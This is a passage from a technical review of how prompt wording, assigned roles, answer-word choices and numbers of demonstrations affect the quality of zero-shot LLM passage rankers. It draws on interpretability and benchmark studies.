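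A larger gap always gives a higher score, so sorting by $\Delta$ produces the same ranking as sorting by score. Suppose three passages have gaps of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. A wording that lowers every gap by 1.5 keeps their order, but one that changes the gaps to −1.0, −0.25 and 0.5 reverses it. Wording therefore affects a pointwise ranking only if it changes the gap by different amounts for different passages, and a good explanation of its effect has to account for that difference. Researchers have looked closely at the role that a prompt gives the model and the words in which the model has to answer.

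### Good and bad search assistants

Sun and colleagues compared one role description with none. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varied the wording of the description. Its template begins "You are a/an {adjective} search assistant that {modal verb} rank passages {adverb}". The positive roles used ten adjectives, such as "talented" and "reliable", and ten adverbs, such as "carefully" and "accurately". The negative roles used ten adjectives, such as "clumsy" and "faulty", and ten adverbs, such as "wrongly" and "badly". With three modal verbs ("can", "will", "shall"), this gives 300 positive and 300 negative roles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, ranked passages under each role.

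On the TREC 2019 queries, the negative roles scored between 0.094 and 0.555. If all 300 were equally good, chance variation across the 43 queries would spread their scores over only about 0.11, on the assumptions used above for Sun and colleagues' prompts. The positive roles varied much less. In pointwise ranking, the positive roles beat the baseline prompt, which had no role, and the negative roles did worse than the baseline. The results were less consistent in pairwise ranking, where most positive roles still helped but some hurt, and some negative roles beat the baseline or even matched the positive ones.

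The range from 0.094 to 0.555 mostly measures how far different words push the model into acting against its task, not how sensitive it is to small changes in wording. A negative role that describes an assistant who ranks passages "wrongly" comes close to asking for a wrong ranking, and a model that obeyed it perfectly would score near zero. The positive roles are a better guide for choosing between words like "capable" and "talented", and their scores vary much less. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the model already tries to do the task well without any role.

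### Tracing a role through the network

To find out where the role takes effect, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, a method that copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Llama-3.1-8B processes a prompt in 32 layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, and every layer adds something to it; the running total is the residual stream. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the vector of the last token, so a role at the start of the prompt can change the answer only if information about it travels to the end. Activation patching looks for the route in three runs:

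1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt with a positive role, such as a capable search assistant, and the program stores its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same prompt with a negative role, such as an unreliable search assistant, and the program records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the program overwrites some of the vectors (for example, those of the role tokens at layer 5) with the ones stored from the clean run. The model computes the rest as usual.

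If the answer moves back towards that of the clean run, the overwritten vectors carried information about the role. The normalised logit difference measures how far it moves:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the gap for a relevant passage is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and patching raises the corrupted gap to 0, the measure is 1/4, meaning the patch restored a quarter of the difference. Patching copies each vector to the same position in the other prompt, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens, which is why the template has fixed slots. Wang and colleagues used ten pairs of roles and 100 MS MARCO queries, half with a relevant passage and half with an irrelevant one.

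In the early layers, patching the role tokens restored much of the clean answer. In the middle layers, some of the effect moved to the task instruction tokens, and in the late layers it was at the last token. Patching the role tokens in the late layers had little effect because their information had already moved to other tokens. Patching the query or passage tokens had almost no effect in any layer. Changing the order of query and passage made little difference, and putting the role directly before the instruction only made the two interact in slightly earlier layers.

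Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, had already applied the method to the same model, with a different contrast. Their clean run contained a relevant passage and their corrupted run an irrelevant one. They found that early layers gather information from the query and passage, middle layers combine it with the instruction, and a few attention heads in later layers produce the "yes" or "no". Put beside the role experiment, this suggests that the model reads a passage in much the same way whatever its role, and that the role comes in when the model turns its reading into an answer. A simple formula for that picture is

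$$\Delta(q,d)=a\,r(q,d)+b$$

where $r$ is the model's reading of the passage's relevance, and the role sets $a$ and $b$. Changing $b$ moves all passages together and leaves the ranking alone. A negative role that makes $a$ negative turns the ranking upside down, and one that brings $a$ close to zero leaves it to noise. This would account for the very low scores. It would not account for any difference between two positive roles, since every positive $a$ gives the same order. Those differences need some interaction between the role and particular passages, which is just what patching barely detected. Patching also found broadly the same route in pairwise prompts, so it does not explain why some negative roles helped there.

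### Attention heads and single words

Patching any single attention head restored little of the difference. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest, in layer 14, restored 12% when patched at the last token. The strongest at the role tokens, in layer 3, restored less than 6%. A low percentage can mean that a head has little effect or that many heads contribute to the effect, so Wang and colleagues also tried switching heads off by replacing their output with zero or with its average.

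They tracked the probability of the answer that the role calls for, which under a negative role means "No" for a relevant passage. With all attention heads active, this averaged 0.790 for positive roles and 0.393 for negative ones, so the negative roles reversed the model's judgement only part of the time. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads for a part of the prompt mostly lowered the probability for negative roles, as expected, but unexpectedly raised it slightly in some cases for positive roles. Most of the change came from irrelevant passages. The same heads mattered when the model reranked BM25's top ten for the TREC 2019 queries, and removing even one could change the result a lot, especially under negative roles. Heads chosen at the last token made the most difference, and those chosen at the query and passage tokens made little.

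The evidence that these are "role heads" is fairly weak. The influential ones sit where Liu and colleagues found the heads that write the yes-or-no answer, and disabling such a head would disturb any yes-or-no judgement, with or without a role. The set also comes from an average over 100 queries. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) starts from the observation that the useful heads can differ from query to query, and a fixed set misses this variation.

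Among single words of the role, patching the adverb restored the most, the adjective less, and the modal verb hardly anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that "wrongly" directs how the model carries out the task, while "clumsy" only describes the assistant. Position may explain part of the difference. The adverb comes after the adjective, and tokens in these models draw on everything before them, so beyond the first layer, patching the adverb's vector also transfers some information about the adjective. A template with the adverb first would test this.

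Information followed the same general route in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the role information reached the instruction earlier in Mistral than in Qwen, where this began at about layer 20. Llama's results on Natural Questions closely matched those on MS MARCO.

### Roles in larger models

All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones seem to be steadier. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) tests six models from 2024 with eight kinds of persona added to the UMBRELA relevance-judging prompt. The personas included a professional search-quality rater, an expert in the query's subject, and a person with no connection to that subject, but none was deliberately incompetent. The study used each model's relevance labels to rank the search systems submitted to TREC in 2020, then compared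 that ranking with the one from human labels. Kendall's τ, the measure in the table, is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Judge | τ without a persona | Range of τ over eight personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.937 | 0.866 to 0.952 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.928 | 0.932 to 0.951 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.932 | 0.911 to 0.946 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.936 | 0.921 to 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.896 | 0.812 to 0.932 |
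| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.902 | 0.627 to 0.849 |

Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in both patching studies, is the least stable of the six. Every persona made it worse, including the sensible ones. These figures concern labels and the order of whole search systems, so they do not show how much a persona changes the order of passages for one query. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the effects Wang and colleagues found are the same size in bigger models.

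The persona results also don't support the popular idea that a role works by calling up expertise. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the human labels better with a persona than without one on 28 of the 54 queries when the persona suited the query, and on 31 when the study had chosen the persona to be as unrelated as possible. For a query about school testing, an unrelated persona might be a designer of nightclub interiors. The difference between 28 and 31 is noise, but if expertise had a real benefit, the suitable personas should have helped on more queries than the unrelated ones.

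### Yes, True or Right

Relevance generation also asks the model to choose between two answer words, and which pair the prompt offers can affect accuracy, though logically it should not. In *FreeRet*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reranked candidates with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes images as well as text, without any training. On an image-classification set, asking for "Right" or "Wrong" gave 5.0% lower accuracy than asking for "True" or "False". The gap was smaller over a suite of 36 datasets that mix images and text. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top candidate was correct.

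| Answer format | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / Wrong | 59.5 | 64.7 |
| Yes / No | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| True / False | 60.1 | 66.7 |
| Multiple choice | 60.3 | 70.7 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's training text, where "Yes" often signals politeness, "No" signals refusal, and "Right" and "Wrong" have a moral tone. The words therefore have associations unrelated to relevance. To test this explanation, they asked the model to reply with one word of a pair without giving it anything to judge, a probe borrowed from work on calibrating few-shot prompts, and averaged the logits over both orders of the two words. "True" and "False" were nearly balanced, while the other two pairs were skewed, and the more skewed pairs had lower accuracy.

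That correlation is based on three pairs of words, and the skew cannot be the direct cause. If a model favours "Yes" by the same amount for every candidate, every gap rises equally and the ranking is unchanged. The skew could still be a symptom of something that does vary between candidates. For example, the logit of "Right" may respond to many features of a text besides its match with the query, which would add noise to the gap. Zhu and colleagues' probe cannot test this because it contains no candidates.

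Their remedy is to ask a multiple-choice question and score the candidate by the probability of the letter A. For a text passage, the prompt could read:

> Query: how long do cooked lentils keep. Passage: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. A. Yes, the passage fully answers the query. B. No, the passage does not answer it. Reply with one letter.

They give two reasons why this should work: the letters have few associations, and multiple-choice questions are common in training text. The format beat Yes/No by 8.4% on the image-classification set, and by 5.4 points with the 7B model over all 36 datasets. However, the options also describe what counts as a match, and "fully" sets a stricter standard than a bare "Yes". Testing the same two descriptions with "True" and "False" in place of the letters would show how much the letters contribute. The gain over True/False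 was only 0.3 points for the 3B model, compared with 4.0 for the 7B model.

### The same question for text rankers

Text rankers use different answer words. *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model* (2023) uses the probability of "True" for its pointwise baseline, while *ReGround* (2026), which matches reviewers' comments to passages of a paper, compares the letters A and B. The evidence does not show that True/False is the better pair. In Sun and colleagues' grid, the best pointwise prompt used Yes/No in 7 of 15 settings and True/False in 2, both with Mistral-7B, although, for the reasons given above, counts of winners are weak evidence.

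The most direct comparison comes from Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*. They reranked passages from eight BEIR tasks with a Google model, FLAN PaLM2 S. Labels of "Yes" and "No" gave a mean nDCG@10 of 0.477, and "Relevant" and "Not Relevant" gave 0.479. The near-tie hides differences in both directions: the second pair was 0.033 better on scientific claims and 0.020 worse on the Signal news collection. Adding a middle option helped more. With "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" and "Highly Relevant", the mean rose to 0.499. The score is then the expected grade,

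$$f(q,d)=\sum_k k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$, counted from 0. Numbers in place of words lost the gain, since a scale from 0 to 2 scored only 0.477, though a scale from 0 to 4 reached 0.502.

The three-way labels show most clearly why wording changes the gaps unequally. With only two labels, the model has to push a partly relevant passage to one side, and many good passages end up with scores close to 1. A middle label separates them. Zhuang and colleagues found that the benefit did not come merely from averaging several probabilities, because ranking by the logit of "Highly Relevant" alone scored 0.501. Having the options in the prompt apparently changes how the model judges the passage, even if the ranking uses only one of them.

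Older work on trained rankers supports the idea that answer words carry useful meaning. In *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) trained T5, a forerunner of Flan-T5, to output "true" for relevant passages and "false" for others, then tried other word pairs. They scored rankings by the average of one over the rank of the first relevant passage. With 2,000 training examples, true/false scored 0.238, the same words with swapped meanings 0.222, "hot" and "cold" 0.205, and two meaningless word fragments 0.163, below BM25's 0.184. With the full training set, all of these pairs scored between 0.340 and 0.355. *RankT5* (2022) likewise found no sensitivity to the target word after ample training. A zero-shot ranker has no ranking examples, so it depends entirely on the meanings the model already associates with the words.

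Some answer-word effects may come from the problem described earlier, where the program scores words that the model was unlikely to write. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software package that asks a model whether an answer is correct, offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and then reads the probability of "True". The three Qwen3 models tested would have replied with a letter. On general-knowledge exam questions, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most about one in eight billion. Comparing the probabilities of A and B after a suitable lead-in predicted correctness much better. Developers should therefore check that the two answer words have more than a negligible combined probability before attributing an effect to the words' connotations.

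Letting the model work through the problem before it answers may also reduce the effect of answer wording. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No" in arithmetic questions for GPT-3.5. Accuracy fell by 15 and 27 points in two settings, but by only about 0.3 points when the prompt told the model to solve the problem first. Pointwise rankers usually take the score from the next token, so the model cannot do this work first.

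### Words in the task itself

A ranking prompt also contains the task, and neither line of work explains why "Does the passage answer the query?" should rank differently from "Is the passage relevant to the query?". Wang and colleagues' patching is poorly suited to that question because it relies on roles with opposite meanings, which make the difference between the clean and corrupted gaps large. For two paraphrases the gaps may be 2.0 and 1.9, and a patched gap of 2.1 would then count as restoring 200% of the difference. The measure is therefore unstable when rewording barely changes the gap. Patching is also harder because paraphrases rarely have the same number of tokens.

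In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) test how much each word of an instruction matters, without access to the model's internals. They replace each word with synonyms or related words, or delete it, and count how often the model's answer changes. In prompts for reasoning and translation, the important words depended on the task, and between 47% and 66% of them were nouns. Wang and colleagues could not have found an effect of nouns, because their template keeps "search assistant" and "passages" fixed. Nobody appears to have run the word-by-word test on a ranking instruction, where the natural measure would be the change in nDCG@10.

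Even a complete list of important words would not be enough to predict whether a prompt will work. About a third of the prompts that people wrote for Arabzadeh and Clarke's pairwise task seem to have failed with GPT-4o, and no one could have identified them in advance from what is known about roles, attention heads or answer words.

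## What happens as demonstrations are added to a ranking prompt

Since nobody can tell in advance which instruction will fail, an obvious alternative is to show the model some solved cases. These demonstrations can convey things that an instruction leaves vague, such as what a typical query looks like or how strictly to judge. They also add computation, because the model has to process them along with every passage, pair or window, unless every prompt starts with the same demonstrations and the software can reuse the work.

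Let $s(k)$ be the mean nDCG@10 with $k$ demonstrations. The total change splits into two parts:

$$s(k)-s(0)=\big[s(1)-s(0)\big]+\big[s(k)-s(1)\big]$$

In most ranking experiments, adding one demonstration to the prompt improves ranking quality, and adding more makes little further difference. Both effects depend on the scoring method, the model and the dataset, and either can be negative.

### One random demonstration

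Drozdov and colleagues tested the effect of a single demonstration in 2023. They drew 100 demonstrations at random and put each one in turn into a query-likelihood prompt for Flan-T5-XXL, which reranked BM25's top 100 passages for the 54 queries of TREC 2020. They then compared each query's 100 one-shot scores with its zero-shot score. Even the worst demonstration beat the zero-shot prompt on 14 queries (25.9%), while the zero-shot prompt beat even the best demonstration on 6 (11.1%). On the remaining 34 queries, the outcome depended on the demonstration.

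The 14 and the 6 are much larger than chance would produce. If the zero-shot prompt behaved like one more random draw, it would come last among the 101 prompts on about one query in 101, and first equally often. Over 54 queries, it would come last about 0.5 times and first about 0.5 times. For some queries, then, adding a demonstration consistently improves or consistently worsens the ranking, whatever the demonstration contains.

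The mean over all 54 queries rose from 0.603 without a demonstration to 0.628 with a random one. Large changes on single queries mostly cancel out in the mean. Drozdov and colleagues drew ten random demonstrations for each of nine test sets, and the ten TREC 2020 means ranged from 0.622 to 0.635, with a standard deviation of 0.0044. If the changes on different queries are independent, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 for a single query.

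Across the nine test sets, a random demonstration raised nDCG@10 by 0.021 on average. On six of them, even the weakest of the ten demonstrations beat the zero-shot prompt. The largest gains were on financial questions (0.429 to 0.486) and Natural Questions (0.449 to 0.493), while TREC 2019 gained only 0.002. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two passages, the best of the ten scored below the zero-shot prompt.

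### From one demonstration to eight

Drozdov and colleagues drew 100 random sets each of one, four and eight demonstrations for the same TREC 2020 queries, and found that four or eight barely beat one. Going from four to eight changed the median score even less than going from one to four. Scores varied slightly less with larger sets, so a larger random set slightly lowers the risk of a bad draw.

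Results varied more with chosen demonstrations. Drozdov and colleagues chose the demonstrations whose queries were hardest for the model to predict from the passage. The next table averages the scores they report for the two TREC sets and seven BEIR tasks.

| Model | Zero-shot | One-shot | Four-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 0.602 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.636 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
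| PaLM 2-S | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.657 |

The first demonstration added about 0.02 to every model's score. Three more added almost as much again for PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, but nothing for Flan-T5-XXL. PaLM 2-S scored higher with four demonstrations than with one on all nine test sets, though Natural Questions accounted for 40% of the total gain. Its score on that set was 0.433 without a demonstration, 0.429 with one and 0.498 with four, so a test that stopped at one would have missed the improvement.

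On TREC 2020, Flan-T5-XXL's score fell from 0.640 with one demonstration to 0.629 with four. The drop came from the particular four used, because the score was 0.644 when Drozdov and colleagues chose four jointly, so that each was still hard to predict after the ones before it. Most comparisons of shot counts don't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of which ones are chosen, because changing the number also changes which ones are in the prompt. With 54 queries, a difference of 0.01 is small enough to come from either.

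### Yes-or-No scoring

All of those results use query likelihood, but *DemoRank* (Liu, Zhu and Dou, 2024) tested relevance generation. Flan-T5-XL reranked BM25's top 100 passages on six test sets, with either no demonstrations or three. In FEVER, one of the six, the task is to find passages that support or refute a claim.

| Test set | BM25 alone | Zero-shot | Three random | Three with similar queries |
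|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.632 |
| Natural Questions | 0.306 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| FEVER | 0.651 | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.402 |
| TREC 2019 | 0.506 | 0.661 | 0.666 | 0.661 |
| TREC 2020 | 0.480 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| MS MARCO | 0.228 | 0.332 | 0.337 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.532 |

Adding three random demonstrations barely changed the average score (0.5196, compared with 0.5219 without demonstrations). Part of the reason could be noise, because Liu and colleagues drew new random demonstrations for each query-passage pair. A shift towards "Yes" doesn't change a ranking if it is equal for every passage, but different demonstrations can shift different passages by different amounts. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because two methods that used the same three demonstrations for every pair scored 0.521 and 0.522. Demonstrations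 with similar queries did a little better, and a selector trained to choose demonstrations reached 0.563.

The contrast with query likelihood is large, since Flan-T5-XL gained 0.024 from a single demonstration under that method. A query likelihood score depends on the user's exact words, so a sample query showing the usual length and phrasing is directly relevant. A "Yes" after a sample passage gives the model much less information. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running both scoring methods on the same demonstrations.

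A few examples also did little to fix poor zero-shot ranking on FEVER and HotpotQA. Flan-T5-XL's zero-shot ranking was worse than the BM25 order it started from on both sets, and much worse on FEVER. Even with demonstrations chosen by the trained selector, it scored only 0.484 on FEVER, compared with 0.651 for BM25. For such a task, a system would do better to skip the reranker than to add demonstrations to it.

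The effect of adding three demonstrations with similar queries varied among other models. Flan-T5-XXL's average over FEVER, Natural Questions and TREC 2019 rose from 0.504 to 0.537, mostly because of its gain on FEVER. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, gained only 0.005 on the same three sets, although its zero-shot average of 0.408 left much more room for improvement. A low zero-shot score therefore does not guarantee that demonstrations will help much.

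Liu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on FEVER and HotpotQA. With their trained selector, ranking quality on HotpotQA fell slightly from two demonstrations to three. They suspect that two already gave the model enough information and that the third added noise, but they did not test this.

### Pairs and sets of passages

Pairwise prompting has produced the largest gain from a single example. In 2024, Sinhababu and colleagues had two open models, Flan-T5-XL and Zephyr (a 7-billion-parameter model tuned from Mistral-7B), compare all pairs among BM25's top 100 passages. Adding one demonstration from a training query similar to the user's raised Zephyr's nDCG@10 from 0.642 to 0.679 on TREC 2019 and from 0.578 to 0.648 on TREC 2020. Flan-T5-XL barely changed, going from 0.657 to 0.654 and from 0.618 to 0.628. Sinhababu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two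 models learned to follow instructions.

The gain partly carried over to other subjects. With demonstrations from web search, Zephyr's score for reranking BM25's top 20 documents rose from 0.657 to 0.679 on the Covid-19 set and from 0.687 to 0.699 on scientific claims. When Contriever retrieved the 20 documents instead of BM25, the score on scientific claims rose more, from 0.563 to 0.626, but the Covid-19 score fell slightly, from 0.499 to 0.496.

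Adding further examples had a different effect on each measure. Zephyr's nDCG@10 levelled off after one demonstration, while its mean average precision over the top 100 kept rising. Average precision takes the rank of each relevant passage, computes the share of relevant passages down to that rank, and averages these shares:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\text{rel}_i\cdot\frac{\text{relevant passages in the top } i}{i}$$

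Here $R$ is the number of relevant passages, and $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. Suppose a query has three relevant passages, at ranks 1, 2 and 40. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/40) / 3 = 0.69. If more examples help the model move the last passage up to rank 15, average precision rises to 0.73, but nDCG@10 stays the same. A user who reads only the first page of results would not notice the improvement. The extra examples could still help a program that uses the whole ranking, for example to label training data for a smaller model.

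Sinhababu and colleagues also tried adding one demonstration to pointwise and setwise prompts, and concluded that it helps neither format. Their results for Zephyr support a milder conclusion.

| Format | Test set | Zero-shot | One unrelated example | One example with a similar query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | TREC 2019 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.556 |
| Pointwise | TREC 2020 | 0.569 | 0.550 | 0.561 |
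| Setwise | TREC 2019 | 0.614 | 0.618 | 0.642 |
| Setwise | TREC 2020 | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.610 |
| Pairwise | TREC 2019 | 0.642 | 0.670 | 0.674 |
| Pairwise | TREC 2020 | 0.578 | 0.600 | 0.646 |

The setwise score improved in every comparison, by 0.003 to 0.027. The pointwise score improved on the 2019 queries and fell on the 2020 queries. Averaged over both sets, an example with a similar query, found by word matching, added 0.014 to pointwise, 0.021 to setwise and 0.050 to pairwise ranking. The pairwise advantage is clearest on TREC 2020, where the pointwise and pairwise prompts scored 0.569 and 0.578 without an example and were 0.085 apart with one.

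Sinhababu and colleagues explain the ordering by saying that choosing between two passages is easier than scoring one or picking the best of several. That may be right, but it explains why pairwise ranking is better overall more readily than why it gains more from an example. Average precision makes the results harder to interpret. It both rose and fell for setwise prompts, and for pointwise prompts it fell more on TREC 2020 than it rose on TREC 2019.

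### Whole rankings as demonstrations

In *Modeling Ranking Properties with In-Context Learning*, Sinhababu, Parry and colleagues (2025) gave larger models listwise demonstrations, which are far longer than the other kinds because each contains a training query, 20 passages and an example ranking. The instruction mentioned only relevance, but the example rankings mixed topics evenly to teach the models to vary their results.

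GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did learn this. On BM25's list for TREC 2019, one example raised nDCG@10 from 0.676 to 0.714 when repeated topics earned no credit, but ordinary nDCG@10 hardly changed. The table compares the zero-shot prompt with a prompt containing one such example. ColBERT is a trained first-stage method that compares texts token by token.

| Model | First stage | 2019, zero-shot | 2019, one-shot | 2020, zero-shot | 2020, one-shot |
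|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ColBERT | 0.736 | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BM25 | 0.703 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ColBERT | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BM25 | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ColBERT | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.770 |

Scores rose in four of the ten comparisons and fell in six, with an average change of −0.002. The paper also reports Llama-3.1-8B on BM25's list, but those zero-shot scores match a different system's scores elsewhere in the paper to four digits. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

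Since the example aimed at variety, a flat nDCG@10 could mean that it taught variety without reducing relevance. That result is little evidence of what a plain relevance example would do. Sinhababu and colleagues also tested an example ranked by relevance. Across the two TREC sets and two sets for fairness research, each with both first-stage methods, GPT-4o-mini's nDCG@10 changed by between −0.006 and +0.012, averaging +0.002. However, the "relevance" order in those examples came from BM25 or ColBERT, not from human judgements. GPT-4o-mini already ranks better than either, so imitating them offered little room for improvement.

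The experiment on the number of examples, also with GPT-4o-mini, tested one to three example rankings and measured variety and fairness. One example gave the best results. The paper describes the effect of adding more as a sudden decline in one place and as no significant gain in another. It offers two possible causes, ambiguity in the examples and a limit on context length. Context length is an unlikely cause for GPT-4o-mini on web passages, because three example rankings of MS MARCO passages contain about 3,400 words and the model accepts 128,000 tokens.

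GPT-4o-mini is two years old, and nobody appears to have published how nDCG@10 changes with the number of demonstrations for the strongest models of 2026. The results for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini suggest that the newer models would gain little from a relevance example in web search, where their zero-shot rankings are already good. They may gain more when a short instruction does not convey what the searcher wants, as with the mixed topics.

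### Models that reason first

The closest recent evidence comes from a different ordering task. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) tests how well language models order texts by reading difficulty, with zero or more examples for each difficulty level. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the model's order matches the true one, rose from 0.603 without examples to 0.646 with one per level, then fell to 0.640 and 0.634 as more were added. On the collection with the longest documents, the correlation fell at every step, from 0.797 to 0.751, while on the one with the shortest it rose at every step, from 0.553 to 0.642. Document length may explain the difference, but the two collections also differ in other ways, including how well the models did without examples.

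The first example helped much less when models reason by default. It raised the correlation by 0.080 when the model gave its score directly, by 0.063 when the prompt asked for reasoning, and by 0.016 for models that reason by default. Most shot-count experiments on search use models that answer directly, so their gains may well overstate what a current reasoning model would get from a demonstration. The readability study did not include search queries, so it is unclear how far the fivefold difference between direct-answer models and default reasoners would hold for search.

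Exact accuracy, the share of texts the model assigned to the correct level, kept rising with each added example on every collection. More examples taught the models the boundaries between levels, which improves labels but need not improve the order. A search system that needs relevance labels could therefore benefit from more examples than one that needs only a ranking.

### Demonstrations in the first stage of search

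Demonstrations can also be given to the retriever that produces the short list. An embedding retriever converts each text into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. It computes the document vectors in advance, so it only has to process the query at search time. In *RARe*, Tejaswi, Lee and colleagues (2024) put five similar queries, each with a relevant document, before the user's query for three strong embedding retrievers. Scores generally fell, except on the scientific-claims set SciFact, where two of the three retrievers improved slightly.

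These retrievers started out as language models and were then trained to compress a short query into a vector. Tejaswi and colleagues suggest that this training can destroy the ability to learn from examples. Another problem is that the examples change the query's vector but not the document vectors.

Tejaswi and colleagues therefore trained the retrievers further on queries that included examples. The table shows nDCG@10 for one of them, E5-Mistral, on ten BEIR tasks outside its training data. The number of examples was the same in training and testing.

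| Test set | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.773 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.876 |
| Covid-19 | 0.729 | 0.790 | 0.733 | 0.796 | 0.861 |
| Mean of the other eight | 0.425 | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.427 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.509 | 0.515 |

The means here are calculated from the individual task scores because the paper's printed averages, such as 0.532 for ten examples, do not match those scores. Almost all of the gain comes from the two scientific collections. On the other eight tasks, the average score stays flat from zero to ten examples. One of these, ArguAna, fell from 0.612 without examples to 0.589 with ten. Its queries are whole arguments, much longer than the queries in the examples, and Tejaswi and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch.

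Each column above comes from a separately trained model, which may explain the dip on the Covid-19 set at three examples. A second experiment trained one model with five examples and varied only the number of examples given at search time. The mean score over the ten tasks was 0.495 with no examples, 0.504 with one, 0.507 with three, 0.510 with five and 0.511 with ten, so more than half of the gain came from the first example.

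Longer examples add more time to each query. On SciFact, five examples lengthened the average query from 12.5 words to 1,251 and raised the time per query from 17 to 711 milliseconds. On DBpedia, an encyclopedia collection with 4.6 million entries and short examples, searching takes most of the time, and the total rose only from 1,563 to 1,889 milliseconds.

*IREA* (2026), a method for retrieving the social norms that apply to a situation, has a cleaner design for comparing example counts because its three-shot prompt keeps the one-shot example and its five-shot prompt keeps all three. Ranking quality rose slightly overall from zero to five examples. From one to three examples, the share of queries with the correct norm in the top ten barely changed, but the norm moved closer to the top.

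Retrievers that are ordinary language models can use demonstrations without further training. In *Effective Dense Retrieval using Only In-Context Examples*, Jedidi, Ali and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to sum up a text in one word, and use the internal vector from which it would generate that word as the text's embedding. They put ten examples in the prompts for both queries and documents, so that both kinds of vector come from a similar context. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average share of relevant documents that ranked in the top 100 rose from 0.522 to 0.558 over ten BEIR tasks, with improvements on eight of them.

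Some of that gain only made up for poor wording in the zero-shot prompt. An earlier zero-shot prompt, worded differently, scored 0.534 with the same model, 0.024 below the score with examples. The largest improvement was on Natural Questions, from 0.688 to 0.803, but the earlier prompt scored 0.818 there without examples. Researchers who compare few-shot prompts with a single zero-shot wording can easily attribute to the demonstrations a gain that a better instruction would have achieved.

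When Jedidi and colleagues added examples to the query prompt, quality generally rose but could fall at 20 examples. On a medical collection, ten relevant query-document pairs raised the score from 0.305 to 0.343, and ten random pairings from the same collection raised it to 0.346. On a collection of scientific papers, relevant pairs raised the score from 0.457 to 0.478, and random pairings raised it to 0.497. Relevant pairs from a news collection raised the medical score only to 0.312 and did not change the score on scientific papers. For this retriever, seeing the collection's vocabulary and style mattered more than seeing which documents answer which queries.

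## Bias from the labels and order of demonstrations

One possible reason a third or fourth demonstration adds so little is that each one also brings an answer into the prompt. Language models tend to repeat answers they have just seen, regardless of what the next item contains. Researchers first studied this label bias in text classification, where it can severely reduce accuracy. A ranking depends only on the candidates' relative scores, so the same bias can leave the order unchanged.

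### Frequent, recent and common answers

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three forms of label bias in GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. In the main test, the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative after reading four worked examples. Changing only the order of the examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

Majority label bias is a preference for the answer that occurs most often among the examples, and recency bias is a preference for the answer that occurs last. The two can conflict. Given three positive examples followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 classified nearly 90% of reviews as negative, although half of the test reviews were positive. With a single example, both biases favour the same answer. On a task with 14 topics, adding one example lowered mean accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because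 the model often repeated the example's topic.

Common token bias comes from the training text rather than the prompt. On the same 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the test set had equal numbers of each. The skew that Zhu and colleagues found between "Right" and "Wrong" is another example of this bias.

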